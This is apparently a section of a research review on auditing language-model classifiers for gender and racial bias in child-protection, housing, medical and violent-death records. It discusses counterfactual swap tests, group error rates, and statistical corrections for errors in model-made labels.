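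This experiment measured summaries, but a biased summary can lead to a biased label. The Toronto model, for example, assessed progress from its own summaries of the case notes. If a summary leaves out a woman's depression, a classifier that receives only the summary cannot detect it. Care workers may also read the summaries. Rickman points out that agencies allocate services by need, so a man with a "complex medical history" could get help sooner than a woman with the same history and a blander summary.

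### Separating sex from rewording

An earlier experiment shows why the control copy is necessary. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Flan-T5 models to find mentions of six social circumstances, such as housing problems and social support, in notes about cancer patients. To test for bias, they had GPT-4 insert a race or ethnicity and a gender into artificial sentences. For example, "Widower admits fears" might become "Hispanic widower admits fears". The team checked the results by hand and kept 419 sentences, 253 of which described an adverse circumstance.

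| Share of pairs in which the label changed | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of a circumstance | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Adverse circumstances only | 9.9% | 18.2% |

ChatGPT also changed its labels significantly more often when the inserted gender was female than when it was male, for mentions of any kind. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. They are also hard to interpret because each test compared a sentence with demographic details to one without, and adding any two words might have changed some labels.

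In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrasing test, the 14.9% figure would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

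Repeated runs of the same text cannot replace a paraphrase as the control. In another of their tests, which covered changes in gender and writing style, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase also has to change about as many words as the edit, because models changed more answers when more of the text was reworded. Even a careful paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which makes the control too strict and can hide a small bias.

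Counting changed labels can miss a bias too. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3 models, from the same family as the ones in Zurich, short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender changed the 32-billion-parameter model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making a person female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. The model was usually too confident for this shift to change its answer. A label such as cooperation, with evidence on both sides, probably has more cases near 50%, where a shift of this size could change the answer.

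### Newer models and ambiguous cases

A diagnosis experiment supports the idea that ambiguity matters. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (September 2026), McCalla, Li and colleagues put the patient's sex, race and other characteristics in a short header and kept the clinical description below it identical. This avoids most of the editing problems but makes the text less natural. They gave 1,152 such descriptions to ten model configurations. When the symptoms clearly met the criteria for anorexia, the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the odds of an anorexia diagnosis for female patients were 0.43 times those for male patients. For example, if the models diagnosed anorexia in 30% of the men, they would diagnose it in about 16% of the women.

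The direction is surprising because clinicians tend to overlook anorexia in men. Researchers therefore cannot predict a model's bias from the usual human bias. The ambiguous cases appear to use only three clinical descriptions, each repeated under 192 headers, so other cases might give quite different ratios.

Models also differ in which sex's urgency they underrate more often. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 gender-swapped pairs from emergency department records and asked five models to rate how urgently each patient needed care on a five-level scale. The rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and in 43.8% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, by far the most of the five. Repeating an identical text changed about 0.4% of ratings, but this baseline does not measure sensitivity to rewording. DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated the urgency of the female version about twice as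 often as that of the male version, while Nemotron underrated the male version slightly more often.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the number of changed ratings in four of the five models. But removing the patient's name, age and gender reduced the share of changed ratings from 11.7% to 0.5% for Gemini-3-Flash. A cooperation classifier could similarly receive reports about "Parent A" and "Parent B", but references to pregnancy or breastfeeding would still reveal which parent was the mother.

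The custody experiment by Harašta and colleagues comes closest to comparing mothers with fathers. They wrote a Czech divorce case and gave one parent a problem, such as heavy drinking, depression or violence towards the other parent. Four models proposed how to divide the children's time. One version named the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. Each model received every combination of version, problem and parent 20 times.

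Eve's circumstances differed from Adam's in both versions, since she had taken parental leave and earned less. A direct comparison between them therefore mixes the effect of gender with that of the facts. Subtracting the difference between Parent2 and Parent1 removes most of this problem:

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Extra gap with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 5 points |
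| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | 0 points |

Each percentage is the average share of time that the model gave to the parent with the problem. Three models gave the mother more time when the names revealed her sex. Llama 3.3 gave Eve more time than Adam, but it favoured Parent2 over Parent1 by the same amount, so the names made no difference. Parental leave and lower pay may have indicated Parent2's sex, in which case subtracting the gap between Parent2 and Parent1 also removes some of the bias.

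The results are preliminary and have no significance tests, and some are very erratic. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Eve an average of 67% of the parenting time when she had repeatedly hurt the children, compared with 8% for Adam when he had done the same, but its answers about Eve had a standard deviation of 34 points. The article does not examine whether the software always extracted the right parent's share. The task also requires a judgement about what should happen, which leaves more room for stereotypes than checking whether a report documents missed appointments.

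### From changed labels to accuracy

If the correct label is the same for both versions and a model labels them differently, at least one of its two labels is wrong. The fine-tuned models in the experiment by Guevara and colleagues gave different labels in 14.3% of pairs, so at least 7% of all their labels were wrong.

A model can pass this test and still be less accurate for one group. A model that labelled every parent cooperative would pass because its answer would never change. More realistically, a model that misreads thin records in the same way for both parents would also pass, but it will be less accurate for fathers if their records are thinner. Conversely, DeepSeek-V3.1 treated the paired emergency patients unequally, although its ratings matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for men and women.

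Combining the swap with expert labels would show how much of the Zurich gap comes from the word "father". Let $c$ be the model's accuracy on the fathers' evidence after an editor has turned the fathers into mothers. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$93-85=(93-c)+(c-85)$$

If $c$ were 87%, calling the parent a father would account for two of the eight points. The other six would come from differences in the reports or in the quality of the expert labels. Changing mothers to fathers in the reports could give a somewhat different split, so researchers should run the test in both directions and report the range. With 100 labelled reports, the test could detect only a fairly consistent effect. Even if no labels changed from right to wrong, at least six would have to change from wrong to right for the exact McNemar test to give a p-value below 0.05.

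Counting changed labels without checking their accuracy would allow a much larger sample, because the experts would have to check only the edits. The largest Zurich model could process 1,000 reports in three versions (original, swapped and paraphrased), five times each, in about 190 hours, half the time it took for the whole archive.

Finding reports in which the person's sex can be swapped is harder. Rickman started with 2,030 descriptions that were long enough and kept 617. Some were dropped because they were duplicates, exceeded 500 words or failed the word count, but Rickman also excluded every text that mentioned domestic violence or a sex-specific condition such as a mastectomy. These exclusions may leave a fairly typical set of records in the care of older people, but in child protection they would remove many of the cases in which a wrong label could do the most harm. For example,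 a classifier may label a mother uncooperative because she avoids meetings with a violent partner, and swapping names and pronouns can't test whether it treats her fairly. For those reports, researchers still need to have experts label real cases and then compare the classifier's errors between groups.

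## Error rates by group in other social-service data

Expert labeling takes a lot of time, so researchers often compare groups using existing records, such as an agency's list of client names or its record of where people ended up living. These records allow larger samples, but they can change what counts as an error. In Zurich, the correct label depended only on what the report documented. When the correct label depends on an event two years later, a model can interpret every note accurately and still predict that event incorrectly.

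### Reading a record and predicting an event

Outreach workers from Breaking Ground, a New York nonprofit, write a note after each contact with someone who sleeps on the street. *Optimal Causal Annotations* (Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou, 2025) introduces a scale for how far such a note shows a client moving towards a housing application, from −1 for a setback to 4 for a new placement. Social work students labelled a sample of notes, and a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 then scored 379 test notes. With similar steps on the scale merged, the model scored 68% of the test notes correctly, and 83% after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples).

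Whether the client later gets a home is a separate question, because it depends on how much housing is available and on another agency that matches applicants with vacancies. Nwankwo and colleagues describe the outcome of a submitted application as largely outside the control of both the client and the nonprofit, and expect case notes to contain little information about it. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026), which also uses street outreach notes, likewise treats progress and placement as separate tasks.

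A model's error rates can differ between groups even when it reads every record correctly. Suppose a man and a woman have equally promising notes and a model predicts housing for both, but only the man gets a place because few vacancies accept women. Equal error rates also don't guarantee fairness. If landlords reject Black applicants more often, a model could predict those rejections very accurately and reproduce the discrimination. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes this point about data that represent a population correctly but reflect real disparities in it, and recommends that researchers state their assumptions about what causes the differences.

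Even in a pure reading task, a model's errors can differ between groups because their notes describe different things. Before fine-tuning, Gemma scored notes that recorded concrete progress 0.92 points too low on average, and other notes only 0.12 points too low. If 30% of men's notes and 10% of women's notes recorded concrete progress, its scores would be too low by an average of 0.36 points for men and 0.20 for women. Fine-tuning would cut this difference from 0.16 points to about 0.08, because it mainly reduced the errors on notes with concrete progress.

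### Housing placement for 471 clients

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, took on the harder task of predicting placement. They used data on 471 clients whom the same nonprofit saw regularly from 2019 to 2021, with about four men to each woman. The outcome was the best housing a client reached by 2021:

- 0: still on the street
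- 1: another temporary place, such as a hospital
- 2: a shelter or transitional housing
- 3: permanent housing

Software turned each client's data, such as age, race, gender and number of past contacts, into a text prompt. Some prompts also contained a language model's summary of earlier case notes. The team tested two of Meta's Llama models (17 billion and 70 billion parameters) and a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees.

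With four possible outcomes, one miss rate per group is not enough. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated two deviations for every outcome $c$ and group $g$:

$$\text{parity deviation}=|s_g(c)-s(c)|$$

$$\text{detection deviation}=|t_g(c)-t(c)|$$

Here $s_g(c)$ is the share of group $g$ for whom the model predicts outcome $c$, and $t_g(c)$ is that share among only the members who actually reached the outcome. Without the subscript, $s(c)$ and $t(c)$ are the corresponding shares for all groups combined. The first formula, for statistical parity, measures whether the model predicts an outcome unusually often or rarely for a group. The second, for equality of opportunity, measures the same thing among only the clients who reached the outcome. The paper reports the mean and the largest deviation across outcomes, for men and women and for white, Black and other clients.

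| Model | Accuracy | Mean deviation in detection | Largest deviation in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 17B | 33.1% | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Llama 17B with summaries | 47.0% | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| Llama 70B | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B with summaries | 30.8% | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 70B | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 70B with summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |

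These numbers understate the gap between men and women because the formula compares each group with everyone. If men with a given outcome outnumber women four to one, the women's deviation is 80% of the gap between the sexes. A deviation of 0.209 for women would then mean that the model's detection rates for women and men differed by 26 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the 70B model more accurate but widened the disparities. Part of the widening may have arisen because the models leaned towards outcome 2 before fine-tuning. A model that predicted outcome 2 for everyone would correctly classify every client with that outcome and no client with any other, regardless of group, so its deviations would be zero. The small deviations of a model that is right 23% of the time are therefore not evidence of fairness.

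Mismatched numbering may also explain the low accuracy before fine-tuning. Nwankwo and colleagues published a prompt for predicting placement from the same data, but it lists transitional housing as level 1 and time-limited rental assistance as level 2, whereas transitional housing is level 2 in the data. If Lee and colleagues reused this prompt, a model that correctly predicted transitional housing would have been marked wrong until fine-tuning taught it the data's numbering.

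Adding summaries to the fine-tuned model reduced both deviations by more than half and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The team then told the model that the strongest predictor of placement in the client's data was the best housing the client had reached before 2019. Accuracy stayed at 68.6%, but the largest deviation rose from 0.097 to 0.470. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hint upset the model's balance between different kinds of information and reinforced historical inequality in access to housing.

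The sample is too small to support that explanation. The team reserved 15% of the clients, about 71 people, for testing. At four men to each woman, perhaps 14 were women, or three or four for each outcome. Suppose 12 men and 3 women reached permanent housing, and the model detected 9 of the men and 2 of the women. The women's deviation is then 0.07. If the model misses one more woman, the deviation rises to 0.33, and if it misses all three, to 0.60. A jump from 0.097 to 0.470 could therefore come from how the model classified one or two people. The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't identify the group or the outcome with the largest deviation.

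The published accuracies do not quite fit a test on 71 people either. Fifty correct answers would give 70.4% and 49 would give 69.0%, but the table shows 70.2% and 68.6%. The team may have averaged several runs or tested more clients than the split implies.

Most of the models detected women's outcomes less often than men's, and the difference was largest after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues think this is because the training data included far fewer women. They tried adding artificial records of women until the training data had about 70% as many women as men, and leaving gender and race out of the prompt. Neither change consistently improved accuracy or fairness. Either the shortage of women in the training data is not the main cause, or the test set was too small to show an improvement.

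### How caseworkers write about Black and white families

Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) obtained the largest set of child welfare notes in any of these studies for *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*. The 3.1 million notes came from an unnamed US county and were written between about 2010 and November 2020, before the current language models. The researchers counted a family as Black or white if caseworkers had recorded that race for more than half of its members, so the comparison uses race as caseworkers perceived it.

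Neither group had consistently longer records. Notes on referrals, the initial reports of concern about a child, averaged 1,485 words for Black families and 1,324 for white families. After the agency opened a case, the notes contained 51 words per day for Black families and 70 for white families.

The vocabulary differed more clearly. Field and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common in notes about one group, then for words used in similar contexts that were not unusually common in those notes. Notes about Black families contained more words about physical punishment and basic needs, such as "belt", "shelter" and "housing". "Heroin", "methadone" and "therapist" were more typical of notes about white families. Much of this difference probably reflects the different reasons families came to the agency's attention. But some of the differences were between near-synonyms. Notes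 about Black families tended to use "whooped" where others used "spanked", and "informed" where others used "stated".

Caseworkers often quote the people they interview, with or without quotation marks, so some notes about Black families contain African American English. A classifier that learned to identify physical punishment mainly from the word "spanked" could miss it in a note that uses "whooped". Field and colleagues did not test such a classifier, but they cite earlier research in which toxic-language detectors wrongly flagged African American English more often.

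Notes about white families also mentioned male caregivers more often, while notes about Black families contained more words for women. A study that compares only mothers with fathers, as the Zurich study did, could therefore miss a larger problem for Black fathers.

### Finding names and linking mentions

The same team tested four software tools that find people's names in text. An agency could use such a tool to search a family's notes for relatives who might take in a child. The researchers searched the notes for the names of clients in the county's records and counted how many of those mentions each tool recognised.

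| Tool | Black clients' first names found | White clients' first names found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaCy | 61.5% | 72.8% | 11.3 points |
| NLTK | 81.7% | 86.7% | 5.0 points |
| Flair, trained on OntoNotes | 95.2% | 97.1% | 1.9 points |
| Flair, trained on CoNLL | 96.2% | 98.0% | 1.8 points |

These figures are for notes on open cases. The gaps for full names and for referrals were in the same direction and ranged from 1.1 to 8.5 points. All of them were statistically significant, as expected with 6.7 million mentions of Black clients' first names and 4.2 million of white clients'. Many clients are mentioned more than once, so the effective sample is smaller, but still far larger than in the other studies here.

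The more accurate tools had smaller gaps in percentage points but not in relative terms. SpaCy missed Black clients' names 1.4 times as often as white clients' names, and the best Flair model missed Black clients' names 1.9 times as often (3.8% compared with 2.0%). Across 6.7 million mentions, the Flair model's gap of 1.75 percentage points amounts to about 117,000 additional misses.

The tools had trouble with unusual spellings and with names that are also ordinary words. Field and colleagues give "Precious" and "Ruby" as invented examples. Names that are also words could cause errors in the reference answers too. If a search for a client called Precious also picked up the adjective, a tool that correctly ignored the adjective would be counted as missing a name. Full names are much less likely to cause this problem, but all four tools still found fewer of them for Black clients.

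A second experiment tested whether models could identify mentions that refer to the same thing, such as "the mother", "she" and "Ms Jones", or two descriptions of one housing problem. Here the correct answers came from people, who annotated 200 notes. The main test used 49 notes about mostly Black families and 31 about mostly white families. The model trained on similar notes scored 1.4 points higher for white families, while another model scored 2.4 points higher for Black families. None of the differences was significant.

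The best model found a larger share of the problems mentioned in notes about Black families than in notes about white families, but a smaller share of the treatments. If this pattern is real, an agency using the model would get a bleaker picture of Black families than the notes give. But the difference for treatments was 2.2 points, and the test notes contained only 42 treatments for Black families and 29 for white families. Finding one more or one fewer treatment would change either group's rate by at least two points.

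### Adding case notes to a risk score

Field and colleagues also rebuilt a statistical model that the county used to help staff decide which referrals to investigate. The model estimated how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years. Their version was a random forest with 818 items from the county's databases, to which they then added 1,000 words from notes written about the child in the previous year. They treated the 25% of test cases with the highest scores as flagged, and counted a flag as false if the agency did not remove the child.

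The abstract reports "little evidence of exacerbated racial bias in risk prediction". Across the whole test set, adding the notes reduced the gap in false flag rates between Black and white children from 1.1 percentage points to 0.4. But only 4,133 of the 14,417 test cases had any notes, and among those cases the gap grew from 2.7 points to 6.2.

| Test cases | Notes added to the model? | False flag rate, Black children | False flag rate, white children | Gap |
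|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 20.8% | 19.7% | 1.1 |
| All | Yes | 20.4% | 20.0% | 0.4 |
| With notes | No | 33.4% | 30.7% | 2.7 |
| With notes | Yes | 43.6% | 37.4% | 6.2 |
| Without notes | No | 16.5% | 14.6% | 1.9 |
| Without notes | Yes | 12.5% | 12.0% | 0.5 |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's published error rates, precision and group sizes, and do not appear in the paper itself. The model learned to treat the mere existence of notes as a sign of risk, so it flagged more children with notes. Because it always flagged a quarter of all cases, it then flagged fewer children without them.

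With the notes added, the overall gap of 0.4 points is smaller than the gap among either cases with notes or cases without them, an example of Simpson's paradox. Among children whom the agency did not remove, about 32% of the white children had notes, compared with 25% of the Black children. Cases with notes are falsely flagged far more often, so this difference raises the overall false-flag rate for white children and hides most of the gap. The county can use the overall figure to assess its whole caseload, but the figures for cases with notes are more relevant to a family that already has a file.

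The notes also helped the model anticipate removals, and more so for Black children. In cases with notes, the miss rate fell from 40.6% to 28.2% for Black children and from 41.5% to 32.7% for white children. The model made about 144 more false flags and 56 fewer misses for Black children, and about 106 more false flags and 27 fewer misses for white children. Whether the fewer misses justify the additional false flags depends partly on how the agency and the courts decided removals. If they removed Black children more readily than white children in similar circumstances, some of the "correct" flags would only predict that bias. Field and colleagues acknowledge that removal may be a biased measure.

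The paper's margins of error of about 0.1 point come from retraining the model on resampled data and ignore chance differences between test cases. An ordinary 95% interval for the 6.2-point gap runs from about 3 to 10 points, so the gap is probably real. We can't tell how certain its growth from 2.7 points is without knowing how many individual flags changed, which the paper does not report.

### Violent death narratives

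In *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives*, Parker (2025) used records from a US government system that collects police and coroner reports on violent deaths. Parker trained distilBERT, a small language model from before the chatbot era, to classify firearm homicides by whether the shooting was a drive-by, whether a police officer fired the shot, whether other people were wounded, and whether the victim was shot at home.

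The correct answers came from codes that trained staff had already assigned from the reports. Parker avoided many of the codes because they combine "no" with "unknown", a problem similar to that of the merged categories in Zurich. The test sets contained 30% of the records, or roughly 16,000 to 23,000 deaths for each question.

Parker compared groups by their F1 score, which combines misses and false flags but leaves out correct negatives:

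$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

The table shows the scores after training on 2,000 records. The percentages in brackets are base rates, calculated from the article's counts.

| Question | White | Black | Hispanic | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive-by shooting | 0.55 (3%) | 0.70 (10%) | 0.61 (16%) | 0.67 (10%) | 0.62 (6%) |
| Shot by police | 0.83 (12%) | 0.79 (3%) | 0.87 (7%) | 0.84 (7%) | 0.67 (1.5%) |
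| Others wounded | 0.43 (10%) | 0.64 (17%) | 0.71 (15%) | 0.64 (15%) | 0.61 (16%) |
| Shot at home | 0.81 (47%) | 0.70 (18%) | 0.68 (19%) | 0.70 (20%) | 0.83 (51%) |

Parker's abstract reports differences of 0.2 to 0.25 between racial and ethnic groups and 0.12 to 0.2 between men and women. The article's results for models trained on at least 1,500 records show wider ranges, about 0.06 to 0.29 between racial and ethnic groups and 0.02 to 0.24 between men and women.

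The article also reports inconsistent scores on whether others were wounded, with 0.66 overall, 0.64 for men and 0.61 for women. A combined score for men and women has to lie between their separate scores, so the overall and group results apparently come from different runs or different data.

A more basic problem is that F1 depends on the base rate. *meval* (2025), which describes software for comparing subgroups, warns that F1 scores are not meaningfully comparable between samples with different base rates. A version of the formula in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) shows why. With miss rate $m$, false flag rate $f$ and base rate $b$, it becomes:

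$$F_1=\frac{2(1-m)b}{(2-m)b+f(1-b)}$$

If the model missed 5% of police shootings and wrongly flagged 2% of other deaths for both men and women, its F1 score would be 0.85 for men and 0.58 for women, because police shootings make up a much smaller share of women's deaths in the data. The actual scores were 0.84 for men and 0.67 for women. This gap is smaller than the one equal error rates produce in the example, so it is not evidence that the model was worse at reading reports about women. The test set would contain only about 51 women shot by police, although the full dataset for this question has more than 76,000 deaths.

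Parker argues that the frequency of an outcome can't explain the differences between groups, because the model did better on white victims of police shootings even though they were less common than Black victims. But the article's own counts show more white victims (2,197) than Black victims (1,189).

Some gaps are the reverse of what base rates would predict. Drive-by shootings were more common among Hispanic victims than among Black victims, which should raise the Hispanic score. If the model missed 10% of drive-by shootings in both groups and had the same false flag rate in both, the rate that produces the Black score of 0.70 would give a Hispanic score of about 0.79. The Hispanic score was 0.61, so the model must have made more errors per actual drive-by shooting for Hispanic victims than for Black victims.

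Shorter records are a plausible reason. In drive-by cases, the median police narrative had 72 words for Hispanic victims and 98 for Black victims, and coroners' narratives were also shorter for Hispanic victims. Errors in the codes could also contribute. Parker did not have new reviewers read the records, so the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

*Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023) recommends comparing miss rates and false flag rates, which do not shift just because one group has more positives. Parker reports only F1 scores for these groups, but must have had the counts needed for both error rates to calculate those scores.

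### Comparing the gaps

| Test | Source of the correct answers | Size of the limiting group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, housing placement | Later event | Perhaps 14 women, across four outcomes | Largest deviation of 0.10 to 0.47, depending on the prompt |
| Field and colleagues, names | County records | 4.2 million mentions | 1 to 11 points |
| Field and colleagues, linked mentions | Human annotation | 31 notes | 0 to 2 points, in both directions |
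| Field and colleagues, risk scores with notes | Later removal from home | About 1,400 Black children not removed | 6 points in false flags |
| Parker, police shootings | Existing codes | About 51 women | 0.17 in F1 |

The gaps are measured in different units, so their sizes cannot be ranked directly. The most dramatic gap, in housing placement, comes from the smallest group and disappears when the prompt changes slightly. The gap in name recognition is the best established, because it appeared with every tool and in both kinds of records, and the correct answers could be checked by searching the text. The best tool missed Black clients' names about twice as often as white clients' names. The ratio between fathers and mothers in Zurich was roughly the same, but it rested on eight misses. However, recognising a name is much easier than judging cooperation, and a current language model may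 not have the older tools' difficulty with unusual names.

The New York data could support a more direct comparison. The 379 test notes already have expert labels for progress, and the nonprofit records its clients' gender and race, so the researchers could calculate errors by group without new labelling. The comparison would still include few women. Only 80 of the notes record concrete progress, and about 16 of those would concern a woman if women appear in them as often as among the 471 clients.

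## How unequal errors distort decisions and statistics

Agencies may combine a model's labels to make decisions about families, and researchers add them up to compare groups. If the model's error rates differ between groups, the comparison can show a false difference or hide a real one.

Stoll and colleagues ran their largest model on all 29,770 Zurich reports. It flagged a lack of cooperation by mothers in 5,261 reports (17.7%) and by fathers in 5,483 (18.4%). The preprint gives 17.5% and 18.3%, which do not quite match its counts. The team warns against treating these shares as true rates, because a model can assess only what social workers write down. The model's errors are another reason for caution.

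### Correcting the share of flagged reports

The flagged share $q$ consists of correct flags and false flags. With base rate $b$, miss rate $m$ and false flag rate $f$:

$$q=b(1-m)+(1-b)f\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad b=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels made by language models. The error rates for Zurich, after weighting the expert-labelled sample to match the archive, are 20.1% misses and 2.3% false flags for mothers, and 32.4% and 6.4% for fathers:

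$$\text{mothers: }\frac{0.177-0.023}{1-0.201-0.023}\approx0.20\qquad\text{fathers: }\frac{0.184-0.064}{1-0.324-0.064}\approx0.20$$

The difference disappears, but this does not establish that mothers and fathers cooperate equally often. The corrected difference has a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points in either direction, ten times the difference in flagged shares. The result also depends heavily on which error rates go into the formula:

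| Error rates used | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| None (flagged share) | 17.7% | 18.4% |
| Weighted, likelier reading of "True" | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| Weighted, other reading of "True" | 25% | 40% |
| Unweighted, likelier reading | 13% | 6% |
| Mothers' weighted rates for both parents | 19.8% | 20.8% |

The fourth row uses error rates taken straight from the unweighted sample. The false flag rates in that sample are too high, so the formula removes too many flags, especially for fathers.

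The last row uses the same error rates for both parents, which widens the gap to one point. When error rates are equal, the flagged difference is the true difference multiplied by $1-m-f$. Equal errors therefore make two groups look more alike. Unequal errors can reverse the groups' order, which equal errors do only if the model is worse than chance. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, expresses the distortion as the difference between the groups' signed errors, where each group's signed error is $f(1-b)-mb$. In Zurich these are about −2.1 points for mothers and −1.3 for fathers, which makes fathers look 0.9 points less cooperative relative to mothers than they are.

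Crayton's example compares how often chatbots made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists after different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.92 overall, but its false flag rate ranged from 2.6% after one prompt to 33.3% after another. According to the scorer's labels, one prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. When a second language model rated the same responses, the increase was 2.3 points and the interval included zero. Crayton also applied the correction above to another pair of prompts, using error rates from 48 responses each, and got an interval from −15 to +20 points.

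Part of this uncertainty comes from dividing by $1-m-f$, which magnifies any mistake in the numerator by a factor of 1.3 for Zurich mothers and 1.6 for fathers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The denominator was only 0.09 for one set of answers and 0.38 for the other. Using one set of error rates for both made the better model look like the worse one, with apparent confidence.

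### Corrections based on individual records

Correcting the share of records with a label is simpler than correcting the relationship between that label and another variable, such as whether children of uncooperative parents enter care more often. Correcting a relationship also depends on which records the model gets wrong.

In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a small language model marked which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. It wrongly flagged almost none but missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than the ones it caught, because postings for better-paid jobs were longer and often mentioned remote work only once. These errors reduced the estimated pay advantage of remote jobs from 15% to about 9%. An audit of only the flagged postings would not have revealed the problem, because nearly all of them were flagged correctly. Labelling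 more postings would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong estimate. A Zurich model that overlooked resistance in long, complicated reports could distort a study of care placements in the same way.

Farahat's remedy is to have people read both flagged and unflagged records without seeing the outcome. The correction then uses the difference between each expert label $y_i$ and model label $\hat y_i$. In its simplest form, for a share:

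$$\hat b=\frac1N\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the expert-labelled sample and $\pi_i$ is the probability that record $i$ entered it. Prediction-powered inference and the related design-based supervised learning extend this idea to regressions. Both methods work without assumptions about how the model errs, but they require the sampling probabilities, which the Zurich preprint does not fully report. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found that design-based supervised learning often removed more bias than prediction-powered inference but performed less consistently across datasets.

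Both methods assume the expert labels are correct. Chew and Williams (2026) relax this assumption in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* by having ordinary reviewers label the whole sample and an adjudicator recheck part of it. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. The adjudicator must also recheck some records on which the reviewers agreed, which did not happen in Zurich.

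*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) combines at least three imperfect sets of labels instead of using expert labels. The errors in these sets must be unrelated after accounting for the true label and measured features of the text, such as its difficulty. Three Qwen3 models would be a poor choice because they probably share mistakes, and repeated runs of one model are even worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) found that ten runs on a balanced benchmark contained as much information as one or two independent ratings.

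Correcting for model errors can also hide real effects. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses with 13 million model-made labels. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Corrections reduced false discoveries to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With only 100 human labels, analyses that used those labels alone had about 10% false discoveries, compared with 30% to 40% for analyses that added uncorrected model labels. An agency with a small sample of expert labels should therefore expect many corrected comparisons to be inconclusive.

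Errors in the group labels themselves can also distort statistics. If an agency has no record of clients' race, a researcher may try to infer it from names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested tools for doing this on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. With every tool, the inferred labels understated the gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters, by 36% to 65%, because each inferred group included people of other races. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable label for about half the voters. It disproportionately failed to label older Black voters, so the gap in average age appeared to be about 10 years instead of 4.3.

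### Several reports about one family

Because a single flagged report is enough to mark a parent as uncooperative for the whole Zurich case, each further report gives the model another chance to mark a parent wrongly. If errors are independent, the probability that a parent who cooperated throughout $k$ reports still gets marked is:

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

The weighted false flag rates for a single report were 2.3% for mothers and 6.4% for fathers. Over five reports, about the number in a ten-year case, the chance of at least one false flag rises to 11% for mothers and 28% for fathers, assuming errors are independent between reports.

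Errors within a case are probably related. The same social worker may reuse a passage or describe a father in the same ambiguous way each time, and the model may misread it each time. Zhang and Martinez allow for this by giving every item its own probability of a flag. Applied to cases, with a correlation $\rho$ between errors in the same case, the formula becomes:

$$1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{(1-f)s+i}{s+i},\qquad s=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

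| Correlation between errors in a case | Cooperative mothers marked | Cooperative fathers marked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% |

When a model's errors are correlated, they affect fewer families, but each affected file contains more of them. A father whom the model misreads once will probably have several wrong flags, which look like independent confirmation to anyone who reads only the flags.

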